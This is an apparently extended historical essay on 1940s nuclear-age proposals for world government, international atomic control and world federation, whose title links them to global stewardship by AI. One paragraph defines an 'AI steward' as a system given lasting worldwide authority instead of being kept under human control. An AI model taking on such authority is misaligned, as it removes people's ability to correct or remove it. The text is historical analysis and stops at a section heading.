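# World government proposals of the nuclear age and what they suggest about global stewardship by AI

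## The atomic bomb and the idea of a world authority in 1945

Between 1945 and 1950, many scientists, philosophers, officials and ordinary campaigners argued that the atomic bomb had made a world of independent states too dangerous to keep. Some wanted a world government, while others wanted only an international body to own or manage the materials used to make bombs. Governments adopted none of these proposals. Political theorists still debate whether the campaigners were wrong or just early, and people who write about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the episode as a precedent.

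The idea of a world authority was already old in 1945. Dante argued in the early fourteenth century for a single monarch who could judge between quarrelling rulers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006). In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a permanent congress of European princes who would jointly make war on any member that defied it. Rousseau thought the plan perfectly rational, but he also thought that only a revolution could bring it about, and that this might do more harm at once than the league would prevent for ages. Harry Truman, the American president who decided to use the bomb, carried in his wallet some lines of Tennyson about a "Parliament of man". *JFK, One World or None* (Wofford and Daley, 2014) traces an American campaign for federal world government back to the war years, before Hiroshima. Harris Wofford founded its student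 wing in 1942. The bomb made the campaign more urgent to its supporters and gave everyone else a particular substance to worry about.

### How uranium becomes bomb material

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, forms of one element that differ in their number of neutrons. Only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction because each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction alone. Engineers therefore enrich uranium by removing uranium-238 until the share of uranium-235 is high enough for their purpose. Most power reactors today use uranium enriched to around 5 per cent, while bomb designers prefer more than 90 per cent.

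Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 per cent is done by the time it reaches 5 per cent. According to the physicist John Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), a plant needs about 232 kilograms of natural uranium to make one kilogram enriched to 93 per cent. By the time the uranium reaches 5 per cent, the plant has discarded all but about 20 of those kilograms and done 71 per cent of the separation work. On Holdren's figures, the centrifuges that keep one large reactor in fuel could instead enrich enough uranium for roughly 15 to 30 bombs a year.

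A reactor provides a second route to a bomb. Some of the uranium-238 in its fuel absorbs neutrons and turns, over hours and days, into plutonium-239, which sustains a chain reaction much as uranium-235 does. Chemists can then extract the plutonium from the used fuel, although Holdren considers this more demanding and more dangerous than enrichment. The United States took both routes during the war, using uranium in the Hiroshima bomb and plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb.

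Holdren's percentages are those of modern reactors, and in 1945 nobody had yet built a power station that ran on uranium. But the work of separation depends only on the concentrations at the start and the end, whatever machine does it, so the overlap existed from the beginning. According to the *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1947), peaceful work and weapons work have most of their stages in common. A state could therefore do only peaceful work for years and still be most of the way to a bomb. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (text at the Atomic Archive), written earlier by consultants to the American government, calls the two kinds of work "interchangeable and interdependent" and concludes that if a government promises to use its atomic plants only for peaceful ends, its neighbours can rely only on its good faith.

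### The United Nations, the veto and the Atomic Energy Commission

Delegates wrote the Charter, the founding treaty of the United Nations (UN), before the bomb became public, and almost none of them knew of the American project to build it. They adopted the Charter in San Francisco on 25 June 1945 and signed it the next day, according to the United Nations' *The San Francisco Conference*. It came into force on 24 October, eleven weeks after Hiroshima.

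Every member of the United Nations has one vote in the General Assembly, but on questions of peace and security the Assembly can only make recommendations. By contrast, members agree in advance under the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, which may include an economic blockade or military action by air, sea or land. The Council has no soldiers of its own. Article 43 committed members to negotiate agreements for lending it troops, but they never concluded one.

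The Security Council has five permanent members: China, France, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom and the United States. In 1945 it had six other members and a decision took seven votes, as the United Nations records in the original text of Article 27; today it has fifteen members and a decision takes nine. On anything beyond procedure, a permanent member can veto a proposal by voting against it, however many others vote for it. If a permanent member abstains instead, the proposal may still pass, according to the United Nations' *Voting System*. Article 27 also requires any member that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement. This duty does not apply to votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto action against itself.

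The founders argued about the veto. According to Origins' *The Signing of the United Nations Charter*, Britain and the United States had both considered weakening or dropping it, but the Soviet Union objected. The great powers kept the veto, which assured them that no majority could commit them to a war.

The bomb then prompted a second round of institution-building. In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow and agreed that the UN should set up a commission on atomic energy. The Soviet side accepted the American draft with one change, which made the commission answerable to the Security Council on matters of security. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* treats this change as important. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Council, while most members of the General Assembly leaned towards the United States.

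On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission in the first resolution it ever passed. The voting record of the UN General Assembly shows 47 states in favour, none against and four not voting. Every state on the Security Council had a seat, plus Canada, which made twelve. Under the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*, the Commission was to make proposals on four matters:

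- the exchange of basic scientific information between all nations for peaceful ends;
- control of atomic energy, so that nations would use it only peacefully;
- the removal from national arsenals of atomic weapons and other weapons of mass destruction;
- safeguards, "by way of inspection and other means", to protect states that kept the rules from those that broke them.

The Commission's work was to proceed in stages, each building the trust needed for the next. The Commission could only make proposals, and any on security went to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members had a veto.

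### From Hiroshima to Korea

The whole episode fits into about five years, and the main attempt at international control into the first eighteen months.

- **6 and 9 August 1945.** The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In the same month Stalin orders a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.
- **15 November 1945.** The American, British and Canadian leaders issue an Agreed Declaration in favour of international control. They give as reasons that the bomb is a means of destruction without precedent, that no adequate military defence against it exists, and that no nation can keep a monopoly of it.
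- **24 January 1946.** The General Assembly creates the Atomic Energy Commission.
- **17 March 1946.** The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which proposes an international body to run all dangerous atomic work, goes to the US secretary of state.
- **14 and 19 June 1946.** Bernard Baruch presents the Commission with an American plan built on that report, adding punishments that no veto could stop. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposes a ban on atomic weapons first and control afterwards.
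- **30 December 1946.** The Commission approves a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The date comes from a newspaper dispatch in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*; the Department of Energy gives 31 December. The plan stalls because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council, and what debate remains peters out in 1948.
- **June 1949.** More than a hundred members of the US Congress sponsor a resolution to develop the UN into a world federation.
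- **29 August 1949.** The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan, sooner than American intelligence analysts had expected, according to the National Security Archive. Truman announces it on 23 September, remarking in the statement that the Truman Library holds that other nations were always going to develop the weapon.
- **25 June 1950.** North Korea invades South Korea, and a war begins that will last until July 1953. The Security Council calls on members to defend the South. It can do so only because the Soviet delegate is boycotting its meetings and casts no veto.
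- **11 January 1952.** The General Assembly dissolves the Atomic Energy Commission and hands its tasks to a new Disarmament Commission.

### Four ideas that people run together

Campaigners in the 1940s, and some of their critics, used "world government", "world law", "federation" and "international control" almost interchangeably. Distinguishing the proposals requires a few terms from political theory. A state is sovereign when it holds the supreme legal power to coerce the people in its territory, an idea Hobbes put in its classic form in 1651. In international relations theory, anarchy means that no authority stands above states, not that there is chaos. Hedley Bull and others have argued that states without a ruler can still form a society with norms they mostly observe. Hierarchy means that a superior authority rules the states.

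| Idea | What the common authority may do | Who commands armed force |
|---|---|---|
| World state, or world government | Govern the whole world as a single authority | The world authority, which alone may use organised force legitimately |
| World federation | Exercise the limited powers in its constitution; member states keep all others | The federation, for the purposes that its constitution lists |
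| International control | Manage or supervise one technology, such as atomic energy | The states, unless they agree to put some force at its disposal |
| Agreement between sovereign states | Whatever the parties have consented to | The states |

The term "world government" leaves open how much the government may do. A federation is a world government with limited powers. The sponsors of the 1949 resolution in Congress asked for a federation with "defined and limited powers adequate to preserve peace" (quoted in Wofford and Daley). Einstein called his 1946 proposal a world government, but it was also a federation by this measure, since he wanted a constitution that governments had approved and a central body with sole control of offensive weapons.

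Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) recommends a "federation" of free states, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that this league "does not aim to acquire any power like that of a state". His proposal therefore belongs in the last row of the table. The word "federation" has caused a different confusion, leading writers to cite him in support of world federalism. Kant did consider a world republic the ultimate ideal, but he did not think the states of his time would accept one.

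The United Nations also belongs in the last row, although the Security Council's power to enforce the peace adds an element of hierarchy. The Charter rests on the "sovereign equality" of the members and bars the organisation from matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except when the Council is using that power. Of the fifty-one members in January 1946, forty-six had agreed on paper to obey a Council that could decide on sanctions or war against them. The other five, which had the largest armies, could each veto any such decision and therefore had no authority above them. Each could also block any amendment of the Charter, so the UN could not become a federation unless all five agreed.

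International ownership of all the world's uranium would have been a strong form of international control, because in the 1940s uranium was the only practical starting point for making atomic explosives or power on a large scale. The body that owned it would have needed mines, plants, scientists and inspectors. It would have had no say over tariffs, schools or tanks, and states would have kept their armies, but its reach would still have been wide. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report expected that if atomic power grew to a large scale, about half of it would come from plants under an international monopoly. The report considered a monopoly over everything atomic so irksome that it might lose the support it depended on.

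A government could still send soldiers to seize an internationally owned mine on its own soil. If the international body could call on stronger force than that government, it would have one of the essential powers of a world government, at least on this subject. If it could not, it would own the uranium only as long as the host state consented, and the arrangement would be an agreement between sovereign states, run by an unusually large staff. International control is therefore a less stable category than the others, and much of the quarrel of 1946 was about whether it would become a form of world government or remain an agreement between states.

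The last case is one power that rules the rest by conquest or threat. The American monopoly of the bomb until 1949 made this more than a hypothetical case, and the writer James Burnham held that a world state could arise in no other way. Such an empire would end anarchy, since there would be an authority above every other state. It would not be a federation, because no constitution would limit it and the other states would not have agreed to join. Whether it counts as a world state depends on the word "legitimate" in the definition. A conqueror may have a monopoly of force immediately, but that monopoly becomes legitimate only if people come to accept the conqueror's right to it, which they may never do. Kant called this outcome universal monarchy and thought it worse than a world of separate states, because its laws would weaken as its territory grew and its despotism would end in anarchy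 again.

An AI steward is an AI system to which people would give lasting, worldwide authority to prevent catastrophes, rather than keeping it under their control. People compare it with the world government proposals of the 1940s because both would set a common authority above all states to deal with a danger that no state can keep out alone, and because both raise the same questions about who would consent to that authority and who could remove it.

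## The movement for a world federation, 1945–1950

Many who campaigned for a world federation after Hiroshima had begun before it. The League of Nations, which governments had set up after the First World War to keep the peace, had failed by the late 1930s. Some who watched it fail concluded that no league of governments could have done better.

### Before the bomb

Clarence Streit, an American journalist, went to Switzerland in 1929 to report on the League of Nations, and its slow collapse helped convince him that democracies should federate on the American model, according to Western Connecticut State University. *Union Now* (Streit, 1939) proposed fifteen founding members, most of them around the North Atlantic. They would share a citizenship, a defence force, a currency, a market without customs duties and a postal and communications system, and would govern themselves in everything else.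 Streit meant other nations to join later, until the union covered the world.

By the summer of 1940 Germany had occupied several of the countries Streit had proposed as founders. Time's *National Affairs* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which he urged the United States to unite with six British democracies "before it is too late". Winston Churchill had offered France a union with Britain on 16 June.

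In March 1941, nine months before Pearl Harbor, both houses of the North Carolina legislature voted for a "Federation of the World", the lower house unanimously and the senate by 45 to 5. The legislators asked the president to call an international convention to write a world constitution. Any nation could join if it held free elections and gave up its armed forces, apart from a constabulary. *The Power Puzzle* (Teichrib, 2004), a critic's collection of the movement's documents, reprints the text.

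Wendell Willkie gave this mood a name with *One World* (1943). He had run against Roosevelt in 1940, and Roosevelt then sent him around the world on a goodwill mission, which the book recounts. It sold 1.5 million copies in four months, according to *For J. Robert Oppenheimer, a Federal Republic of the World* (Shevtsov and Daley, 2023). The book was a travelogue and did not offer a theory of world government.

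Emery Reves argued in *The Anatomy of Peace*, published in 1945 a few months before the first atomic test, that nations go to war because no law stands above them. He thought treaties were not enough because they bind governments, and only other governments can force a government to comply. Real law, in his view, applies to individuals. If a ruler prepares an attack in breach of a treaty, other states must threaten or fight his whole country, but under a world law a court could try him. Joseph Baratta, in his history of the movement, *The Politics of World Federation*, traces this idea to Alexander Hamilton, who thought the great flaw of the first American union was that it legislated for states instead of for the people in them. Nearly all the later designs adopted this principle, though they disagreed about other things.

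### Five designs

The atomic bomb led scattered supporters of world government to draw up competing plans. From 11 to 16 October 1945, about fifty people met in Dublin, New Hampshire, at the invitation of the New York lawyer Grenville Clark, the recently resigned Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts, and two others. A large majority declared that the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August had shown the United Nations to be inadequate, and called for a world federal government to replace it. Five people, including Streit and Roberts, agreed with the aim but wanted the United States to explore a "nuclear union" of free nations at the same time. They used "nuclear" to mean that the union would be a nucleus, not to refer to the bomb.

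| Design | Powers | Votes | Armed force | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streit's Atlantic union (1939) | Defence, citizenship, trade, money, communications | One house by population, one weighted towards the largest states | A union defence force | Democracies first, others later |
| Dublin conference (1945) and United World Federalists (1947) | Only those needed to prevent war | Weighted by population, resources and industry, in the Dublin version | World inspectors and police | Amend the UN Charter or call a new convention |
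| Montreux declaration (1947) | World affairs, including ownership of atomic development and a power to tax | Left open | A supranational force; nations keep only police | UN reform, plus an unofficial assembly by 1950 |
| Chicago draft (1948) | Peace, and also taxes, money, trade, transport and migration | One delegate per million people, who elect a council | A federal force under seven "Guardians" | A text for public debate |
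| Atomic scientists (from 1945) | Atomic energy for some, the abolition of war for others | No agreed scheme | No agreed scheme | Public education and pressure on governments |

The scientists' entry is vague because their plans were vague. *Splitting the Atom and Uniting the World* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, describes physicists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, who hoped for a world government led by scientific expertise but had very different ideas of what that meant. Pacifist internationalists wanted an authority that would end war, while more pragmatic colleagues wanted one that would control nuclear energy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, agreed in print in June 1946 that there could be no permanent peace without world government. According to Shevtsov and Daley, however, he proposed a world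 government only "in the field of atomic energy", with no legal veto.

Albert Einstein helped found the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, chaired the advisory board of United World Federalists and let the local Student Federalists meet in his living room in Princeton. Edward Teller, later the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, praised the Chicago draft of a world constitution in 1948 and wrote that Americans "must work for World Government". The movement could therefore claim support from scientists who agreed on very little else, but scientists never drafted a world constitution of their own, as lawyers and professors did.

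### Security only, or justice as well

Clark thought that nations would hand over only the minimum of power needed to keep the peace, and could add more by amendment once the federation had earned their trust. This position became known as minimalism. United World Federalists (UWF) adopted it when five American groups merged to form the organization in Asheville, North Carolina. SNAC's *United World Federalists (U.S.)* (2016) dates the merger to 23 February 1947. In their founding statement, the members asked for a "world government of limited powers adequate to prevent war", with jurisdiction over individuals in those matters.

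Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, a professor of literature at the University of Chicago, thought that such a government would be a world police state. He believed injustice caused war, so a federation that could punish aggression but not address its causes would end up defending the distribution of wealth and territory that existed when it was founded. His position became known as maximalism. He was secretary of the Committee to Frame a World Constitution, which Robert Hutchins, the university's chancellor, chaired from November 1945. According to a story in Time, Charles Lindbergh, the aviator and former isolationist, phoned Hutchins to ask what this world government was, saying he might support it if he knew, and Hutchins told him to call back in about two years.

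Lindbergh got a full constitution in answer. *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) gave the world government power to raise taxes, issue money, control credit, regulate commerce, run transport where necessary and supervise laws on migration. It would have the final word on borders and on the creation of new states. It would take over, at a fair price, any business that had become a transnational monopoly, and would help poor states pay for schooling and social security. Earth, water, air and energy were to be the common property of the human race. The states would keep all other powers, though few of these were important.

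The minimalists stopped short of this because they wanted the Soviet Union in the federation. A government that regulated property and trade would have to choose between capitalism and communism, but one that controlled weapons might not. At its first General Assembly in 1947, UWF dissociated itself from anyone who would exclude the Soviet Union or welcome its refusal to join, according to Yoder in *The United World Federalists*. Alan Cranston, its second president, argued that people set up governments because they have to live together and find it difficult, so it made no sense to wait until they were like-minded. Streit's supporters replied that a federation without shared values could not work.

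Hal Draper, a socialist who attacked the movement in June 1949, noted that UWF wanted universal membership and so did not propose to enforce a world bill of rights, which would have kept the Soviet Union out. Its members trusted that freer contact between peoples would spread democracy anyway. Draper replied that Stalin's government could foresee this as well as they could and had every reason to refuse to join. He also pointed out an inconsistency. UWF argued in its literature that a federation without the Soviet Union would merely tighten one of the two armed camps, but also that the willing countries should federate without the Soviets if they refused. This criticism seems fair, because the federalists had a good argument for including everyone but no separate argument for federating without the Soviets.

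*The Development of United World Federalist Thought and Policy* (1955), a review in the journal *International Organization*, found that federalists who wanted every nation in the federation nearly always wanted it to have limited powers, while those who would begin with a few nations wanted broader ones. One would expect this, since the more the members differ, the less they can agree to do together. The Chicago committee was the exception. It wanted to include every nation and grant the federation almost every power, which made its design the hardest to win support for.

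### How to share the votes

Every designer of a world parliament had to find a compromise between one vote per state and one vote per person. The first rule would give New Zealand as much weight as the United States. The second would give China and India about a third of the votes between them, and in the 1940s neither the Americans nor the Russians were likely to put their armies under such a parliament.

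Streit's union was the easiest case, because all fifteen members were democracies and the United States was the largest. The Spectator (1939) described the distribution of seats in its review of his book. Seats in the lower house were allotted by population, roughly one for every million people, which gave the United States 126 and New Zealand two. In the upper house the United States had eight seats, Britain and France four each, and the other twelve members two each. The Americans would therefore have had a fifth of the forty seats in the upper house and about two-fifths of those in the lower.

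At Dublin, Clark's majority asked for "weighted representation" that took account of natural and industrial resources as well as population. UWF endorsed no particular formula, and Draper quotes a pamphlet in which it admitted that its principles were "phrased in general terms". Clark later worked out the numbers with Louis Sohn, a Harvard lawyer who had also been at Dublin. Their *World Peace through World Law*, first published in 1958, proposed an assembly of 625, with 30 representatives each for the United States, the Soviet Union, China and India, 16 each for middling powers such as Britain and Japan, and one each for the smallest states. Baratta lists wealth, education and traditional rank among the things they weighed. The scheme therefore openly gave a Chinese voter much less weight than an American one.

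The Chicago committee tried to avoid giving openly unequal weights to nations. Voters everywhere would elect one delegate per million people to a Federal Convention, which would have had well over two thousand members at the time. It would meet for thirty days every third year and divide into nine colleges, one for each cultural region. These regions included Atlantis, for the United States and kindred nations, and Eurasia, for Russia and its neighbours. The United Kingdom could choose between Europe and Atlantis, and Pakistan among three regions.

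Each college would nominate 27 candidates from its region for the World Council, which would make the laws. The whole Convention would then pick nine from each list and add eighteen members from anywhere, for a total of 99. Every region would have at least nine seats, whatever its population, but would not have the final say over who filled them. Indian and Chinese delegates, for example, would have helped to decide which nine Americans sat on the Council. The committee wanted councillors who answered to the world, though some American voters might have objected to foreign delegates helping to choose theirs.

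### Soldiers, inspectors and Guardians

All five designs took some power over weapons away from states, and the federal ones provided soldiers or police to enforce this. World Federalist Movement's *Montreux Declaration* (1947) came out of the first congress of the World Movement for World Federal Government, in Montreux, Switzerland. It called for nations to disarm to the level needed for internal policing, while the federation kept armed forces strong enough to protect itself and its members. The federation would also own and control atomic development and any other discovery "capable of mass destruction". Max Habicht, the Swiss lawyer who opened the congress, described an international police force that could "compel every human being anywhere in the world" to obey the law, as quoted in Democracy Without Borders' *The Montreux Declaration for Federal World Government Revisited* (2022).

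Only the Chicago committee wrote down in detail who would command the force. It gave command to a Chamber of Guardians made up of the president of the world republic and six members of the Council, with a former president sitting in without a vote. Serving officers could not be Guardians, and no region could supply more than two of the seven. The Chamber would limit the size of each state's militia, and any forces or arms factories above that limit would belong to the world government. Its technical and strategic decisions would be final, and it could keep them secret. In an emergency it could propose suspending freedom of speech, the press, assembly and travel for six months at a time, but each suspension would need the approval of two-thirds of the Council and two-thirds of the high court, the Grand Tribunal.

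The committee was clearly worried about tyranny. It limited the president to a single six-year term, required the next president to come from another region, and created a Tribune of the People to take the side of minorities in court. But the president also ran the executive, chaired the Guardians and sat as chief justice. He appointed the sixty judges of the Grand Tribunal, though two-thirds of the Council could veto his choices.

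A president who chose loyal judges could have made himself very hard to remove, while in charge of the only serious army in the world. Impeachment needed three-quarters of the Council and three-quarters of the Tribunal, so sixteen of the Tribunal's sixty judges could block it. Twelve seats on the Tribunal fell vacant every three years, so a president would fill 24 in a normal term, and the first president would have appointed all sixty. States would also have been unable to leave, since the republic was to be "indivisible and one".

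### How to get there

The official route ran through the United Nations. Article 109 of the Charter allows for a general conference to review it, and UWF wanted the American government to call one. Any permanent member can block an amendment, but federalists cited American history as a way around this rule. The first American union also required unanimity, and the delegates who met at Philadelphia in 1787 decided that their new constitution would take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. Federalists argued that a Charter conference could do the same, with a large majority of states and perhaps three or four of the five great powers. The comparison leaves out the important fact that a Soviet Union outside the world federation would have frightened people, as Rhode Island did not when it stayed outside the American union for a while.

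In 1953 Clark and Sohn proposed a revised UN Charter that would come into force once four-fifths of all nations, with five-sixths of the world's population between them, had ratified it. Only China, with more than a sixth of the world's people, could have blocked it alone. The threshold had to be high because the new organisation would include every nation and none could withdraw.

A minority of federalists did not expect governments to vote to reduce their own power, so they wanted the people to elect delegates directly to a world constitutional convention. Henry Usborne, a Labour member of the British Parliament, led this campaign and aimed to hold the convention in Geneva in December 1950. Farmer's *Plan for Representation in World Constituent Assembly at Geneva, 1950* proposed choosing the American delegates through the states, bypassing the national government. Voters in each state would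 elect delegates, and the governor or another official would issue their credentials. Because delegates would have to leave their jobs, they would earn the salary of a United States senator.

According to Baratta, most supporters of this route also valued it as a way to put popular pressure on officials. In 1948, Garry Davis, a young American veteran, showed what such pressure might look like when he pitched a tent on UN territory in Paris, declared himself a citizen of the world and opened a registry for others. More than 500,000 people signed up, according to Daley (2018) in *HG Wells and the War to End War*, though signing required no sacrifice.

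The Montreux congress brought together more than 400 people from over twenty countries and endorsed both routes, urging the public to press for changes to the Charter and calling for an unofficial constituent assembly to meet no later than 1950. It also accepted starting with regional federations, so long as they did not become blocs. A few days later European federalists met in the same town, where the British delegate F. L. Josephy argued for both a world government and a European federation. She said a world government could have power only over international relations, atomic energy, armed forces and strategic bases, but Europe needed a complete federation, with an economic plan that would constrain Germany.

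Streit thought the democracies should unite all at once, and he used to say that the most dangerous way to cross a chasm is in two steps. F. L. Schuman, who thought an Atlantic union would make war more likely, used nearly the same line against his own gradualist opponents and credited it to Lloyd George.

### Members, resolutions and hearings

Clark and the organisers of UWF believed that world federation would remain a dream until it became an issue in domestic politics, so they built their organisation to lobby Congress. They organised most of its chapters by congressional district and set up others on college campuses. Cord Meyer, the first president, was a Marine who had lost an eye on Guam and had attended the San Francisco conference as an aide to one of the American delegates. In November 1948 he announced that UWF had spent $550,000 on expansion and had 600 chapters, and he wanted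 one in every community.

The five groups had brought about 18,000 members into the merger. By 1949, on Yoder's figures, there were 45,000 members in 720 chapters, each member paying three dollars a year. Baratta puts the peak at 47,000 in the same year, and Daley, who works for the organisation's successor, says nearly 50,000. Draper, who had no reason to exaggerate, wrote in mid-1949 that it claimed 30,000 or 40,000. These counts are reasonably close for an organisation that was growing quickly, though the higher ones come mostly from sympathisers. The World Movement reported 73 member organisations in 22 countries in 1950, with 151,000 individual members, of whom perhaps a third were American.

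These numbers are small compared with the movement's reach in American politics. By 1948 Robert Lee Humber, a North Carolina attorney who lobbied the states almost single-handedly, had persuaded sixteen legislatures to pass resolutions for world federation. Daley gives a total of at least thirty, without a date. In the autumn of 1948 Connecticut voters backed the federalists' position by 130,548 to 11,467, after Massachusetts voters had backed it by about nine to one in a referendum. None of these votes was binding, since states do not make foreign policy, but the politicians who took part evidently saw little risk in them. In the 1947–48 school year, high-school debaters across the country argued over whether to establish a federal world government.

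The federalists won many sponsors in Congress but few commitments. In 1948, Representatives Walter Judd and Brooks Hays introduced a resolution asking the president to convene the Charter review conference, which would have begun the official process of revising the Charter. The 1949 resolution named a world federation as a fundamental objective of American foreign policy but set no date and called for no conference, so a member could sponsor it and still vote for the entire defence budget. Baratta counts 111 sponsors in the House, among them John F. Kennedy, Christian Herter and Jacob Javits, and Richard Nixon supported a similar bill. In the Senate, Charles Tobey and twenty-one others introduced the same proposal.

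Eight thousand people came to Madison Square Garden in June 1949 to support the resolution and hear Supreme Court justice William O. Douglas speak for it. The House held hearings in 1948 and 1949, and the Senate in 1950. UWF also sought an amendment that would let the United States join a world federation, as the Dublin conference had recommended, but the effort failed in 1950.

The disagreement at Dublin had by then reached Congress. Hubert Humphrey, Wayne Morse and Claude Pepper supported a world federation in the Senate, while William Fulbright and Estes Kefauver supported Streit's Atlantic union. Judd, who had introduced the resolution of 1948, also supported the Atlantic union.

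## The argument that the world must unite or perish

Supporters of a world federation and supporters of an Atlantic union wanted different things from Congress, but they gave much the same reason for urgency. This was the one-world argument, which held that in the atomic age humanity must accept a world authority or be destroyed.

Einstein was the argument's most famous advocate. In October 1945 he joined Owen Roberts, Senator Fulbright, the novelist Thomas Mann and others in calling for a "Federal Constitution of the World", according to *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* in Teaching Social Studies. His fullest early statement was an Atlantic Monthly article that the radio commentator Raymond Swing wrote from their conversation. The New Zealand Herald reprinted it on 31 October as *Control of Atomic Bomb*.

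Other scientists made their case in *One World or None* (Masters and Way, 1946), a 79-page paperback of short chapters by physicists, a general, a newspaper columnist and others. It cost a dollar and sold more than 100,000 copies. Time's reviewer, in *World War III Preview*, found it calm and hair-raising.

Nobody set the argument out as a formal proof, but these texts support a version with four premises:

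1. No defence against the atomic bomb exists, and no country can keep the means of making it secret for long.
2. Sovereign states that hold such weapons will in time go to war with one another.
3. Only an authority above the states, with a monopoly of military force, can prevent this.
4. People can build such an authority and keep it from becoming a tyranny.

Someone who accepts 1 to 3 but not 4 has to conclude that humanity is doomed, so Einstein needed all four to recommend anything. Many of his colleagues did not go that far. From late 1946, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which he chaired, circulated a list of six points. The list said that there was no defence, that other nations could rediscover the process, and that international control and, ultimately, the elimination of war were needed, but it did not mention world government. Einstein (1945) had already complained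 in a letter to his friend Otto Nathan that physicists shied away from the "ultimate conclusion", a world government that would have the only armed forces.

"None" also went further than Einstein's initial view. In 1945 he thought an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity, but that enough thinking people and books would remain to restore civilisation. By the time of *Atomic War or Peace* (Einstein, 1947), he expected little civilisation to survive.

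### No defence and no lasting secret

In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), which he edited and partly wrote, the Yale strategist Bernard Brodie explained why earlier standards of air defence no longer applied. On 28 August 1944, the best day of London's defence against German V-1 flying bombs, the defenders stopped 97 of 101. Brodie remarked that if the other four had carried atomic bombs, the surviving Londoners would not have thought the record good. A defence against atomic bombs has to be nearly perfect, and no air defence has ever come close to that.

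The physicist Louis Ridenour titled his chapter of *One World or None* "There Is No Defense". The Federation of American Scientists (2007) credits him with foreseeing the cruise missile. In another chapter, Edward Condon worried that agents could smuggle a bomb into a city in pieces and leave it in a cupboard, where no radar would detect it.

One could still object that a country might make itself a poor target, as the United States could have done by dispersing its industries and breaking up its large cities. Einstein was glad that it had not, because he thought other governments would have concluded that Americans were resigned to atomic war and preparing for it. His argument is weak in that it would also count against nearly any precaution. But no large country ever dispersed its cities on the necessary scale, so the objection was never tested.

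A more serious dispute was over how long the United States could keep the secret of the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build one, and many Americans believed the cost would stop other countries from trying. Einstein said that Americans often made the mistake of measuring things by money, and that what a country needed was materials, trained people and a decision to use them. He did not expect the United States to keep the secret for very long.

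Brodie guessed five to ten years, but the Soviet Union took four, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, chiefly the physicist Klaus Fuchs. The spying also supports Einstein's point, since a secret that thousands of people must share is hard to keep. For defence against long-range missiles, the United States today has a few dozen interceptors, while Russia has well over a thousand warheads on such missiles. After eighty years, this premise has held up better than any of the others.

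### Whether armed states must go to war

Einstein wrote that war was certain as long as great powers were sovereign, though he declined to say when it would come. He thought this problem was older than the bomb, which had only changed how much a war would destroy.

Einstein explained the mechanism in an open letter of October 1947, reproduced in The Mahurangi Magazine's *To the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1947). With no reliable authority above them, the leaders of every government must act as though war will come eventually. The steps they take on this assumption, such as stationing troops abroad or stockpiling uranium, frighten other governments, which respond in the same way. Political scientists now call this the security dilemma. Einstein thought ideology had little to do with it, and that the United States and Russia would have been under similar strain if both had been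 capitalist, communist, or monarchies.

In the same month Leo Szilard, the physicist who had first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, wrote that if the trend continued for six months, the course of events would more likely than not be out of the control of both governments. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and American and British aircraft supplied the city until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The two sides did not fight. Either Szilard was wrong, or by "out of control" he meant something that could be true even of a crisis that ended peacefully.

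Brodie accepted that there was no defence and no lasting secret, and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. His argument is the origin of the theory of deterrence, which holds that a state can prevent an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. It goes roughly as follows:

- A government starts a war because it expects to gain more by winning than it loses by fighting.
- If the victim can strike back with atomic bombs, even the winner will lose its cities, and no victory is worth that.
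- The attacker does not have to be certain of retaliation. A good chance of it is enough, or even a belief that there is a good chance.
- So a state's first task is to make sure that it could still retaliate after a surprise attack, and armed forces exist from now on mainly to avert wars.

Brodie argued that if 2,000 bombs can destroy a country's economy, a side with 6,000 has little advantage over a side with 2,000, so numbers matter less than in earlier arms races. He thought the lack of a defence against the bomb, which led Einstein to despair of sovereign states, might keep those states at peace.

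Einstein had seen this possibility. He told Nathan that fear of war's horrors serves both as a deterrent and as a motive for preventive war. A government that expects its rival to have the bomb soon may prefer to fight now, an idea that Bertrand Russell explored in public during the American monopoly. By 1947 Einstein thought the United States had to make and stockpile atomic bombs to deter an atomic attack. But he objected to Washington's refusal to promise that it would use them only for this purpose, because other countries would conclude that it regarded the bomb as an ordinary weapon. He therefore disagreed with Brodie mainly about how long deterrence could last.

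Brodie's theory also depended on conditions that did not yet exist. In the 1950s most American bombers stood on a few airfields, where a surprise attack might have destroyed them. A side with vulnerable bombers has to launch early or lose them, and a rival who knows this has a reason to launch even earlier. Missile submarines, which the United States first sent on patrol in 1960, mostly solved this problem because an attacker cannot find them all at once. But deterrence works only on people who choose to start a war, and offers no protection against a government that wrongly believes it is already under attack.

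### Whether only a common authority can keep the peace

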